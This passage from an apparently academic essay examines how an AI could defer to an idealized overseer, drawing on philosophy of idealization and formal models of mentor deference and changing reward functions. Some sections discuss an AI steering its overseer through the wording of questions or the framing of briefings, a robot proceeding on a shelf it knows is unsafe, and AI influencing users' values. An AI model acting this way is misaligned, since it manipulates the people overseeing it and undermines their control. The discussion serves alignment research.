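Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a project that Chang leads with the roboticist Nick Hawes to develop such systems. For example, if the choice between two job applicants were hard, the program would flag it to the hiring committee. The committee would decide which values mattered most, and its decision would also affect how the program handled later applicants. The team is also developing an app to help people with hard choices in their own lives. The project was planned for one year and uses simplified "toy" models, so it is only a first step towards showing that a program can tell a hard choice from one where it merely lacks information.

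Cheng reports Chang's argument against having an AI predict a commitment instead of asking the person to make it. Machines can predict how we would commit, Chang says, but their values will diverge from ours if we don't actually commit. Suppose the AI correctly predicts that the manager would commit herself to the wetland if asked to choose. Without asking her, it releases the water and gives the birds more weight from then on. The next spring, it treats a choice as easy even though she would still find it hard, because she has never committed herself to the wetland.

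This argument depends on Chang's view that commitments create reasons. Someone who rejects that view can still object that the AI has treated a predicted decision as one already made. A drawback of the proposal is that someone has to be available to commit, and a reservoir may need a decision at night.

### Picking

People can select an option without preferring it to the others. In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser call this picking, and distinguish it from choosing, which is taking an option because we prefer it. We pick when we are indifferent between the options but would rather have one of them than none, as with identical tins of soup on a supermarket shelf. The shopper has a good reason to take a tin, but no reason to take one particular tin rather than another.

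Chang uses "picking" only for options that are equally good, but the word is also useful for any selection a person makes without preferring what she takes. The manager may pick in this wider sense if the gates have to be set by evening. Her case still differs from the shopper's, because a small discount on one tin would settle the shopper's selection, but the five extra hectares from the lined canal would not settle hers.

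Picks can also be predictable. If the tins at the front are easiest to reach, someone who had watched the shop for a week could predict most of the picks, even though the shoppers don't prefer those tins. The manager might release the water nine times out of ten because the form on her screen lists that option first. The AI could learn this habit and predict her decisions accurately without learning what she wants, because she may have no preference between the options.

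### Is there a true preference underneath?

A designer might reply that the form's layout is a distraction, and that if we removed its effect, perhaps a preference would appear. Many economists have taken this approach to choices that depend on apparently irrelevant details, such as which food a cafeteria displays most prominently. They try to work out what people would choose with full information, unlimited attention and complete self-control, and treat that as people's real preference.

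In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object that this approach assumes a rational agent inside each person, with consistent preferences that faulty psychology distorts. To test this assumption, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has ordinary human feelings but no limits on his reasoning. He might want the cake when it is at the front of the display and the fruit when it is not. He can feel this way even if he knows everything about both foods and how the display affects him, and has made no error in reasoning. Removing the errors from an ordinary diner's choices therefore may not reveal a preference that is independent of the display.

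The same could be true of a manager who leans towards holding when her form lists the barley first, and towards releasing when it lists the birds first. Velleman's example of the photograph and the number raised a similar problem for Brandt. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden add that correcting mistakes need not solve the problem, because a preference can depend on context without involving a mistake. They don't show how common such preferences are, which is a question for experiments.

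Daniel Hausman replied in *On the Econ Within* (2016) that economists can correct mistaken preferences without assuming an inner rational agent. If a diner takes the cake only because he wrongly believes that it contains no nuts, his choice is poor evidence of what is good for him. What he would choose after learning about the nuts is better evidence, even if he has no consistent ranking of every dessert. Hausman's argument seems right, and it justifies telling the manager about the spillway. But correcting errors can leave some options unranked. An economist can accept that, but an AI that must do what the informed overseer would decide still needs a decision to follow.

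The errors are also hard to identify from behaviour alone. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that the same behaviour is compatible with very different combinations of preferences and mistakes. It even fits the theory that a person consistently does what she least wants, and favouring simpler explanations doesn't rule such theories out. The designer therefore has to make assumptions about what counts as a mistake before the AI can remove any.

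### What an accurate prediction reports

Many AI systems learn preferences with a model that cannot represent the manager's state of mind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the most common one, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability that a person makes choice *c* is proportional to

exp(β × U(*c*)),

where U(*c*) is the expected utility of the choice and β measures how reliably the person takes the better option. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the manager takes the lined canal over plain holding 99 times out of 100, and splits evenly between plain holding and releasing. The even split means that the model must give plain holding and releasing the same utility. It must then predict that she will take the lined canal over releasing 99 times out of 100 as well, whatever the value of β. If she actually splits about evenly there too, the model cannot fit her behaviour.

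An AI that used this model would mistake her lack of a preference for indifference, and would decide what happens to the wetland on the basis of five hectares. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest models that allow incomplete preferences, for example by giving each option a range of utilities instead of a single number. Such a model could fit all three results. It could also help the AI notice when it is predicting a pick, because a small improvement to one option would barely change the forecast even though the AI knew the manager well.

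Asking her would not necessarily reveal a preference she already had, either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values. If the AI asks how many hectares a breeding season is worth, the manager may think about it for the first time and answer 300. She may stand by that figure for years, and the AI can then treat it as her view. But if she would have said 500 if the AI had first asked about the farms, the question did not uncover an existing figure.

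D(F, r, z) can therefore stand for either the action the manager would take with full information or the action she would prefer, which are usually the same. If the AI specifies every detail, down to the layout of the form, there may be a definite fact about which action she would take, and the AI may predict it correctly every time. But it would still be wrong to tell the farmers that the manager would have wanted the water released, because it has predicted only that she would have released it.

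Acting on such predictions one at a time can also go against a preference she does have. Suppose that on Monday the manager can either hold the water with the lined canal or plan to release it, and she chooses the release. By Tuesday the association has withdrawn its offer, and before the gates open she changes her mind and chooses to hold the water without the lined canal. Chang calls this kind of loss "normative leakage" and argues that hard cases rationally permit it, because people should be free to change direction even when they lose something by it. It is less clear that an AI should change direction on the manager's behalf. If it predicted both choices correctly and acted on each, the farms would save 400 hectares when they could have saved 405, which she preferred all along.

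## Philosophical arguments: which idealization counts

People who want an AI to follow a better-informed overseer usually want her to meet other conditions too. The manager could read every report on the barley and the birds and still decide badly because she is exhausted or has only ten minutes. A designer might therefore specify that she also has enough time, a calm mind, empathy, consistent judgments and a chance to consult others. These additions make up the idealization, the z in D(F, r, z). Each can change her decision while the facts stay the same, so somebody has to judge whether the change is for the better, even if the addition sounds like an obvious improvement.

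A designer might ask for the decision the overseer would make if she were calm. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a man trapped by a boulder who will die unless he cuts off his own hand. He can't face doing it, though he would want himself to if he could step back and reflect. Few people would say he should give in to his panic. The manager is upset too, because she dreads telling her neighbours that their crop will fail. In her case it is less clear that calm would help. Her distress may cloud her judgment, or it may be how she notices what she owes them. A designer who asks for her calm decision has assumed that her distress clouds her judgment.

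The other additions raise similar questions. If empathy improves her decision, the designer has to specify whom she should empathize with, and whether that includes birds. A night's sleep would let her recover from a bad day, but ten years of reflection might change her values. Consultation requires a list of people to consult and a rule for handling their disagreements.

Consistency may look like a matter of pure logic. Suppose the manager compares the options two at a time. She prefers holding the water to releasing part of it, releasing part to releasing all, and releasing all to holding. Her preferences run in a circle, and someone could profit from her by charging a little for each swap. She can break the circle by reversing any one of the three comparisons:

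| Comparison she reverses | Her new ranking | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Hold over part | part, release, hold | part |
| Part over release | release, hold, part | release |
| Release over hold | hold, part, release | hold |

She could consistently choose any of the three actions. She could reverse whichever comparison she feels least sure about, but then the designer has decided that her confidence should determine the choice.

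Carlsmith gives eight examples of people whose desires seem to need correcting, and he thinks only one is a straightforward factual mistake. In that example, a man wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot that feels nothing. Most of the others have to set one part of themselves against another, like the woman who wants a colleague to fail and suffer but wishes she didn't.

### Why improve a judgment at all?

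Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asked what could justify such improvements. Ordinarily, the justification is accuracy. People check a watch's batteries, for example, because they want it to show the right time. But many philosophers who idealize are subjectivists, who hold that an option is good for a person *because* she would want it under the right conditions. On this view, there is no prior fact about the option's goodness for her to get right, so subjectivists cannot justify the conditions on the grounds that they make her more accurate. Some critics suspect that subjectivists choose the conditions to reach verdicts they already believe on other grounds.

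An AI designer faces the same question, and the answer affects what deference is for. If there is a fact about what is best for the valley, and the manager's calm decision tracks it better than her upset one, the designer has a good reason to ask for the calm one. But that reason depends on her accuracy, so if the AI finds a more accurate guide, her authority would have to rest on something else, such as the valley having appointed her. If instead an action is right because she would choose it, the AI can't do without her, but the designer needs some other reason to prefer her calm decision to her upset one.

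Sobel replies that the improved person is right about what each option would be like. This supports giving her accurate and vivid information, but it gives less support for making her calm or consistent, since she may know exactly what a failed harvest is like whether or not she is upset. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a rejoinder to Sobel, begins by observing that philosophers who base value on people's responses rarely count all of those responses, so they need to explain which ones they count.

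Another reply compares values with colours. Perhaps a tomato is red only because it looks red to people, yet nobody would judge its colour under a blue lamp. This shows that subjectivists can idealize the viewing conditions without believing that redness is independent of viewers. But people agree that daylight is the right light for judging tomatoes, while the two advisers to the dam authority disagreed about whether the manager's loyalty to her neighbours helped her judge well or distorted her judgment.

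Jian (2020) argues in *Misinformation, subjectivism, and the rational criticizability of desire* that even correcting false beliefs needs a defence of this kind. Followers of Hume deny that reason governs what people want for its own sake, but they also dismiss desires that rest on misinformation. Jian argues that they can do so only by relying on a "feasibility principle", which already places a rational limit on the content of desire. If that is right, even using the spillway readings to correct the manager's wishes requires a rule about what it is rational to want, though very few people would reject that rule.

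### Choosing the idealization from outside

A designer still has to choose z. Carlsmith considers choosing it without reference to the person's attitudes, based on her actual attitudes, and based on the attitudes she would have if idealized. He finds problems with all three.

Carlsmith thinks that human beliefs, habits and values are too tangled to separate the values out the way one can with a robot's code. Engineers could make a robot far more knowledgeable while checking that the line "maximize paperclips" stayed the same. Idealizing a person is supposed to turn the tangle into coherent values, so a designer choosing an idealization from outside can't test it by checking whether it left the person's values unchanged.

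Full information is the best candidate for an idealization that needs no further defence. Someone who knew everything would have no reason to put off deciding in case she learned something new. Carlsmith finds this appealing, but he doubts that a fully informed person would be recognisably human. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. He says that it is a bit like happiness, although it probably isn't conscious, and that he can't explain its appeal to anyone with an ordinary brain. Carlsmith can create either this world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe. He still can't tell whether galaxy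 Joe has seen something precious or has just become alien to him.

He adds that someone deciding whether to put down a dog would hardly consult a galaxy-sized mind that had started out as the dog. He admits the comparison is imprecise but sees no obvious reason why the human case should be different.

A designer can avoid galaxy Joe by asking the manager to understand only what is relevant to the gates, but even modest learning can raise the same doubt. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. Whether he "really" values egoism or altruism then depends on whether his idealized self has read the book. He could see it as brainwashing or as a more compelling vision of life, and he knows he would see it as the second after reading it. Knowing this in advance doesn't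 tell him whether his idealized self should be someone who has read it.

Carlsmith discusses a test for excluding such influences, which is to distrust any method of persuasion that would have worked whatever its message. A drug or a hypnotic pattern of pixels that could convince someone of anything would fail the test. Growing up in a town would also fail to some extent, since people, including the manager, become attached to whichever town they grew up in. The novel might pass, because its method may work only for egoism.

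Full information also doesn't settle how to weigh what one knows. Many philosophers recommend reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her general principles and her judgments about particular cases until they fit together. Someone still has to decide how much a simple principle should count against a strong intuition. One suggestion is to use whichever balance works best in physics or mathematics, where we can check the answers. Carlsmith asks why that balance should carry over to a subject where, according to subjectivists, there is no independent answer to check.

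### Using the person's own standards

If facts about the world don't determine which idealization counts, perhaps the manager can, since she may already have views about when she decides well. If she trusts her decisions after a night's sleep, the AI can consider what she would decide after one. This is attractive because nobody imposes a standard on her. Coherent extrapolated volition relies on something similar.

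But she may be as divided about how to decide as she is about the gates. Some days she thinks she should be impartial, and other days she thinks impartial people make poor neighbours. Carlsmith compares looking for a procedure to resolve this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to vote on it using the best system. Her answer could also depend on the weather or what she had for breakfast. Even if there is a fact about what she would say in each case, she may not have a settled plan for working out her values.

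Even a settled view about procedure might not deserve to be treated as final. The woman with the sadistic desire also wants to be rid of it. We naturally side with the second desire, but it is still a desire, and being about the first doesn't explain why it should take priority. People also make mistakes about procedure. If the manager endorses strict impartiality and then learns that it would make her indifferent to her brother's farm, she might reasonably conclude that something is wrong with strict impartiality. A designer who treats the manager's present view of procedure as final rules out revising it in response to such a discovery.

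Saying that the AI should use the procedure the manager would endorse if she were idealized is circular, because "idealized" is the word that needs defining. We can try to avoid the circularity by requiring the idealization to be self-ratifying, meaning that the manager, having undergone it, would want the AI to ask the version of her that it produces. But in the case of the sound spillway, both candidate idealizations pass this test and lead to opposite decisions. The calm, impartial manager would release the water, and she thinks that an impartial person should decide. The loyal manager would hold it, and she thinks that no one without her ties to the valley should have the job.

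Carlsmith points out that brainwashing would also pass the test of self-ratification, in which the changed person endorses the process that changed her. Someone who had turned a person into a paperclip maximizer could probably also get her to describe the process as seeing the light. Self-ratification is therefore too easy to achieve, and it is only loosely connected to what the person cares about before the change.

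More checking doesn't obviously help. Suppose a person's values are whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies reviewing every step. Carlsmith asks why not use a hundred copies, or a billion years, or reviewers for the reviewers. Any stopping point leaves some step unchecked, and a longer process might have found a mistake in it. In practice, people stop when more thought isn't worth the time, but that doesn't justify stopping a process whose output is supposed to *define* the right answer.

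Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves are only advisers. A friend of his worried that his own idealized self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith responds that the friend could then refuse to listen to that self.

### Letting the actual self choose

*Too many cooks* (Horne 2022) builds a theory around a choice of this kind. Horne argues that idealization brings back the hard choices that arise when many different things are worth pursuing. Subjectivists might hope to avoid these choices, since one person's desires seem easier to compare with each other. Horne's example is Greenie, who wants health, happiness, intellectual stimulation and close relationships, and very strongly wants to protect the environment. Fully informed versions of her could be a conservationist in Rangat, a marine biologist in Port-aux-Français, a climate scientist in New York or a green-tech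 investment banker in Brussels. One could also be a contented eco-terrorist, because full information and consistency don't rule that life out. The conservationist is horrified by the terrorist's violence, and the terrorist despises the conservationist for doing so little.

Horne objects to picking the ideal self who most resembles the actual Greenie, because there is no agreed way to measure resemblance. We could count the values the two share, or weight those values by strength or by how long Greenie has held them. More importantly, we idealized Greenie because her present views may be mistaken, so it is strange to choose an ideal self for its closeness to those views.

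Horne also considers a vote among the ideal selves. Imagine that the manager's ideal selves rank the options for a sound spillway as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Share of ideal selves | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | hold | part | release |
| 35% | release | part | hold |
| 25% | part | release | hold |

If the option with the most first choices wins, the AI should hold the water. The Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, so for every hundred selves a partial release gets 125 points, a full release 95 and holding 80. If we eliminate the option with the fewest first choices and transfer its votes, the partial release drops out and a full release beats holding by 60 to 40. Horne is fairly confident that some voting procedure could always give an answer, but in this example each of the three procedures picks a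 different option. He objects to voting because ordinary people couldn't work out the result, and might not feel inclined to act on it if they could. The winning option might have got its votes for incompatible reasons.

Horne prefers what he calls the trusteeship solution. We imagine that the actual person can see all her ideal selves, with their plans and reasons, and chooses which one to trust. She should then do what that self wants her to do. Horne argues that the choice can be up to her, even though idealization was meant to correct her ignorance and inconsistency, because every candidate is already informed and coherent and none has a better claim than the others. He thinks people already reason a little like this when they pick a role model, or turn down a job because of who they would have to become to succeed in it. She can't simply switch later to a self she passed over, because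 her ideal selves next year will be idealizations of someone who made this commitment and invested in it.

This fits the view that an overseer is in charge of her own standards, but it doesn't guarantee a single answer. Horne says the theory works only if the actual person would respond in a determinate way to her ideal selves. Nobody could survey them all, and if she met them one at a time, she might prefer whichever came first. Another problem matters more for overseers than for private individuals. Horne allows that Greenie might look at the eco-terrorist and feel, with a rush, that this is what she has been looking for all along, in which case an AI that took its standard from her choice would be deferring to a terrorist.

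### Convergence, vagueness and small steps

The choice of idealization may matter less than these cases suggest, because most reasonable ones may lead to the same decision, a possibility Carlsmith takes seriously. If the process is long and careful enough, it may not matter much which books someone reads first or how many copies of them do the thinking. We don't know whether this is true, and we would still have to say which processes count, though not very precisely if nearly all of them agreed.

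Partial agreement may also be enough. Carlsmith suspects that few, if any, of his plausible ideal selves would devote their resources to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him even if they disagree about much else. Likewise, the calm manager and the loyal one both refuse to hold water behind a failing spillway. A designer can accept a vague Z in that case, but when the spillway is sound, the vagueness affects the decision itself.

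A commenter on Carlsmith's arguments proposed improving people in small steps, with the person at each stage approving the next step. For example, the manager as she is now approves a week's rest. Once rested, she approves a conversation with a hydrologist, and after that conversation she decides what comes next. This is harder to satisfy than self-ratification because the approval comes before the change rather than after it, so a brainwasher would need the victim's permission first. The commenter thought the method most useful for a few early steps that remove obvious obstacles, such as urgent danger or destructive conflict, after which the hard questions about which idealizations are best return. The commenter also accepted that even simple steps involve value judgments, because people have conflicting desires and a step may strengthen some at the expense of others.

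Small steps can also add up to a change that the person would have refused at the start. The manager might approve each of twenty steps and end up with no attachment to the valley. She might have two acceptable first steps, rest or a long talk with her brother, that lead to different results. Railton's step-by-step extrapolation had the same problem, since its result could depend on the order of the steps.

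Some people argue that there is nothing to lose by betting that careful reflection leads everyone to the same conclusions. If it does, anyone who relied on her present convictions would miss those conclusions, and if it doesn't, no outcome is better than another anyway. One reader of Carlsmith objected that this is true only for people who don't yet know what they value. Someone with firm convictions could give up something worth fighting for in exchange for the largely arbitrary result of some procedure. The reader suggested cautious procedures that fill in the uncertain parts of a person's values and leave the firm ones alone. If the manager is certain that the farms should never lose more than a tenth of their summer water, the AI could keep that limit fixed and idealize only the manager's other values.

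The dispute about convergence now extends to AI reasoners. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives odds of about 60% that people could, at least in principle, build AIs that get the important moral questions right. One proposal is an "escalating ladder", in which human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether they agree with the graders. The best AIs then grade the next generation, and so on. This can work only if people and AIs can recognise better philosophy than they can produce, as a reader can recognise a great philosopher without being able to write the same book. Builders could train several such lines of AI and trust the answers on which the lines converged. Another proposal, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is to train AIs with different rules of reasoning,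 find out which rules do best on questions with checkable answers, and then ask those AIs about ethics.

Bentham's Bulldog also gives reasons to doubt that this would work. Careful reasoning might only make an AI's views more coherent, in which case an AI that began with bad intuitions would end up consistently wrong. An ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might be equally good philosophers. Carlsmith's question about borrowing standards from physics also applies to Shulman's proposal.

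In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Joel Leibo and several co-authors reject what they call the axiom of rational convergence, the assumption that under ideal conditions, rational agents who kept talking would eventually agree on a single ethics. They consider this doubtful and unnecessary, and propose that AI designers treat lasting disagreement as normal and let standards vary with the community and the context.

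Neither side has shown what would happen under ideal conditions, since nobody has observed them. Agreement among AIs would be some evidence for convergence, but not much if they had all learned from the same human writing and initial graders, because they could share the same mistakes. Disagreement among people is also indirect evidence about a single overseer. Farmers and birdwatchers might never agree, even if every reasonable idealization of the manager led to the same decision. Their disagreement is more directly relevant if the overseer is a committee that includes both groups.

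Bentham's Bulldog also argues that if the right answer depends on what people would care about under certain conditions, an AI should find it *easier* to discover, because it can check what they would care about. That seems right for a single overseer once the conditions are fixed. But an AI could predict what both the calm manager and the loyal manager would decide and still have no way to check which decision to follow.

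### When asking changes the answer

Asking the manager how she wants the AI to idealize her may not settle which idealization counts. Carlsmith explained why in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), which he wrote in a personal capacity, though he works at Anthropic. By human-like philosophy he means extending concepts to unfamiliar cases in the way people would want on reflection. There may be no objectively correct way to do this, but people may still care that AIs do it their way, even if they can't say what that way is.

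Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. People can recognise brainwashing, but they are much less sure about emotional rhetoric. An advanced AI could predict and control people's responses far better than any advertiser or parent, and it would constantly have to decide which ways of talking to someone were manipulative. Carlsmith gives three reasons why it might be unable to ask a human. The case may be too complicated for a human to understand, or there may not be time. Even in a simple case with plenty of time, the AI may foresee that the person will answer A if it presents the question one way and B if it presents it another.

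Suppose the reservoir AI predicts that the manager will say yes if it asks, "Should I do what you would decide if you were calm and fair to everyone?" and no if it asks, "Should I ignore what you feel for the people you grew up with?" In her case, both questions describe the same idealization, so the AI selects her answer when it chooses the wording, even if it says nothing false. Showing her both descriptions would probably be fairer, but the AI would still have to choose their order and how much to explain, and it may be able to predict the effects of those choices too.

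Carlsmith doesn't think every question of this sort is dangerous. AIs can often just ask, and people get philosophical questions wrong all the time without causing a catastrophe. Seeing that an AI shouldn't kill people or lie about its motives also takes no subtle philosophy. So he would first build AIs that follow instructions and don't go rogue, then use them to help with the harder questions. He worries that questions about manipulation can't be put off that long, because the AIs people use for this research will already be able to manipulate them.

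## Mathematical models of deference and changing values

If the reservoir AI can foresee which wording will make the manager say yes, it partly chooses the decision it then follows. Several researchers have proved that an agent can learn to act well and safely by deferring to a mentor. Their proofs cover the manager only if her answers meet their assumptions, above all about whether the agent can affect those answers.

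### Three guarantees for an agent with a mentor

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple problem to explain why an agent might need a mentor. The agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever ("Heaven") and the other to low reward forever ("Hell"), where reward is a number that measures how well each step went. With no further information, the agent can't guarantee a good result, because it may discover which action is which only by ending up in Hell. A mentor who already knows which action leads to Heaven can show the agent which one to take.

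Cohen and Hutter propose a cautious agent with a mentor. The agent assigns a probability to each of many world-models, which are candidate descriptions of how the world responds to actions. It selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a fraction β, then follows the plan with the best worst-case result across them. Suppose the reservoir AI gives 96% to a model in which the spillway is sound and 4% to one in which it fails. With β at 0.95, the first model alone exceeds the threshold, so the AI ignores the possibility of failure. With β at 0.99, it must include the second model and account for possible failure in its plan.

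Besides their result about performance, Cohen and Hutter prove one about safety. Let E be any event that has never happened, such as a flood in the valley. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the probability that the agent initially gave to the true world-model and c is a constant that depends on E. The bound shrinks to zero as β approaches 1. For the proof, they construct a second world-model that matches the true one until E happens and gives zero reward for ever afterwards. No experience before E can tell the two apart, so a cautious enough agent keeps the second model on its list. Any plan that causes E then has a worst case of zero, and the agent either finds a better plan or hands over to the mentor. The designers don't have to know how to describe E, although a program has to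 be able to recognise it within certain limits of time and memory.

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) use a simpler way to make an agent cautious. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a large negative reward, −L, is also possible. Once the agent is used to good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. If it assigns probability p to receiving −L from now on, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. It defers to a mentor whenever its expected value is −1 or lower, which must happen once p reaches 2/(L + 1), or 2% when L is 99.

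This agent also hands over at random, less and less often, so that it can learn from one or more mentors. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the number of steps on which it does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), where T is the total number of steps. Ignoring constants, that is about 10,000 of the first million steps. Cohen and Hutter gave no such rate. If L is large enough, the new agent is also never the first to cause an event that a short program can recognise. Each extra bit in the program doubles the L required.

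Plaut and colleagues assume less about the agent's beliefs and more about the world. At each step, their agent sees the current state and may ask the mentor, who shows it what she would do there. The agent applies her answer to similar states, which is less reliable the less similar they are. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state. Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps, so both approach zero per step. They say that earlier proofs of this kind for agents that ask for help and can make irreversible mistakes covered only a finite number of states.

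### A mentor whom the agent can sway

In Cohen and Hutter's model and in Ebtekar and Cohen's, each mentor follows a fixed policy, but her answers can still vary with the history, including any briefings the AI has given her. A manager might hold the water after a briefing that starts with the farms and release it after one that starts with the birds. That is still a valid mentor policy, so the theorems apply to her.

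However, these guarantees compare the agent with the mentor from the current history onwards. After either briefing, the AI has to do as well as a manager who has heard that briefing. The AI can meet this guarantee in both cases while holding the water after one briefing and releasing it after the other, and the guarantee provides no reason to prefer either briefing.

The safety results help a little. A sufficiently cautious agent won't send a misleading briefing if no mentor has ever sent one and a simple enough program could recognise it. But once the manager's staff have sent one briefing of each kind, the agent has a precedent for both. Ebtekar and Cohen also point out that each mentor inherits the past actions of other policies, so a manager who takes over after a month of one-sided briefings makes her choice in a situation that the AI created.

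In all three papers, the agent tries to match the mentor's reward rather than her judgment. In an example from Cohen and Hutter, the mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns 1 while tails earns ½. Their agent learns to pick heads more than half the time, however cautious it is. That is an improvement if the mentor was tossing the coin out of ignorance. But if the manager tosses a coin each spring between the farms and the wetland because she thinks that is a fair way to choose, and the reward favours the farms, the agent will favour them too. Likewise, if the calm manager and the loyal manager were two mentors for Ebtekar and Cohen's agent, the "best" mentor would be the one who earned more reward, so whoever wrote the reward function would have settled the dispute between them.

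The difficulty for Plaut and colleagues' model is deciding what counts as a state. If the state describes only the reservoir, the manager gives different answers in the same state, and learning from one answer will mislead the agent about another. Including everything she has been told in the state restores a single answer but slows learning. Their bound on regret over T steps grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. With one dimension, the bound on average regret shrinks like T^(−1/4), so it takes about 10,000 steps to fall to a tenth of its starting value. With ten dimensions, it takes about 10²² steps. An agent may do much better than these worst-case bounds, but describing what a person has read and lived through would take far more than ten numbers.

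### A game with private knowledge on both sides

In Tong's model, the AI can change the overseer's decision by asking her a question. In each round of the game behind the warehouse example, the robot proposes an action and either goes ahead or asks. The operator decides whether to trust the robot or oversee it, which means checking the proposal and correcting it if necessary. Tong writes the operator's values as θ and the condition of the shelf, which only the robot knows, as ω.

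Asking carries a penalty of 100, and overseeing carries none. The operator will oversee only if she thinks the chance of a bad shelf is above 430/(430 + 840), or about 34%, and she thinks it is 30%. The robot can work out that she would let the move go ahead, so asking would incur the penalty and change nothing. It doesn't ask, and the move goes ahead on a shelf that the robot knows is unsafe.

This changes if they agree in advance that the robot asks only when the shelf is bad. She can then infer from its question that the shelf is bad, and she stops the robot. The robot assigns a 50% probability to her having values of this kind, so the agreement is worth 0.30 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 more per round, on average, than never asking. Over repeated rounds, she can also learn about ω from the robot's questions and from what happens after it acts.

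The robot's question wouldn't count as manipulation, because it changes only the operator's beliefs. In Tong's definition, θ is drawn once, before the first round, and stays fixed throughout the game, so the game can't represent a change in values like the one a month at the wetland might cause in the manager. If the question made the operator more afraid of accidents, the 840 in the calculation would depend on whether the robot had asked, and the value of asking would depend on whether it was calculated using her values from before or after the question.

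### Letting the values change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop the assumption of fixed values. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that earns rewards by acting in a changing world, and extend it to a dynamic-reward version, or DR-MDP. It has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of states the world can be in.
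- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how she evaluates what the AI does, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI.
- T gives the probability of the next world state *and* the next cognitive state, given the present ones and the AI's action.
- R_θ gives the reward for each step as a person in cognitive state θ would score it.

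The AI's action can therefore change the person who evaluates it. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy maximizes expected total reward under every reward function R_θ the person could come to have.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and if it does nothing, he returns to his original state. The original Bob scores being shown a conspiracy theory at −100 and being left alone at +10. Bob the conspiracy theorist scores them at +100 and −100. If the AI shows him conspiracy theories at all three of the first three steps, the original Bob scores the first at −100, and the conspiracy theorist scores the second and third at +100 each. The total is +100. Doing nothing three times earns only 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. The totals are different if one version of Bob scores every step:

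| Who scores the three steps | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| The original Bob | +30 | −300 |
| Bob the conspiracy theorist | −300 | +300 |
| Whoever Bob is at each step | +30 | +100 |

The first two rows show that the example is normatively ambiguous. Most readers will side with the original Bob, but Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same mathematics. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. When she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once she is energised, she scores it at +100 and wishes the AI would always nudge her, even when she is tired. Many people side with the energised Diana, or at least aren't sure. Since the numbers are the same in both cases, a rule based only on them cannot favour both the original Bob and the energised Diana.

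The manager's month at the wetland could be like either example. If the spillway is sound, the case is ambiguous, because the two ways her month away could go lead to different best policies. A case can more easily be normatively ambiguous than lack a well-defined informed decision, because Θ includes every cognitive state the AI could bring about, even by lying. A designer can remove some of the ambiguity by excluding lies from the admissible routes, but this requires a judgment from outside the model.

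### Why a bigger state doesn't choose the judge

A natural reply is that Bob's cognitive state is just another fact about the world. Adding θ to the state and using one fixed reward function that depends on it would turn the problem back into an ordinary Markov decision process.

Carroll and colleagues answer that the new reward function still has to be specified. When the AI shows the original Bob a conspiracy theory, his cognitive state changes, and he values that step differently before and after it. The function could use his state at the start of the step, which gives the last row of the table and makes him a conspiracy theorist. It could also use the state he ends up in, or one he is never in. Listing his cognitive state records who he is at each step but doesn't determine which score should count.

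They also prove that a designer can always rewrite the problem with a fixed reward by storing the entire history in the state, but the designer must first choose a rule for scoring whole histories.

Scoring each step by the current self can even go against what all the selves want. In another of their examples, the person's first self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the influenced self scores them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction at every step. Over three steps, inaction scores 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, while influencing the person at the first two steps and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The second total is higher only because the influenced self scores both options higher. Adding the scores assumes that the two selves use the same scale, and Pettigrew's weighted average of past, present and future selves must assume this too.

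### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose scores count. Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, matters for several of these rules. In it, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him to become a poet, but he would then hate being one.

| Objective | Whose scores count | How it fails |
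|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as he is at each step | Makes Bob a conspiracy theorist, because his later approval outweighs his first objection |
| Final reward | The person as he is at the end | Ignores every earlier objection, so any influence is acceptable if it leaves him pleased |
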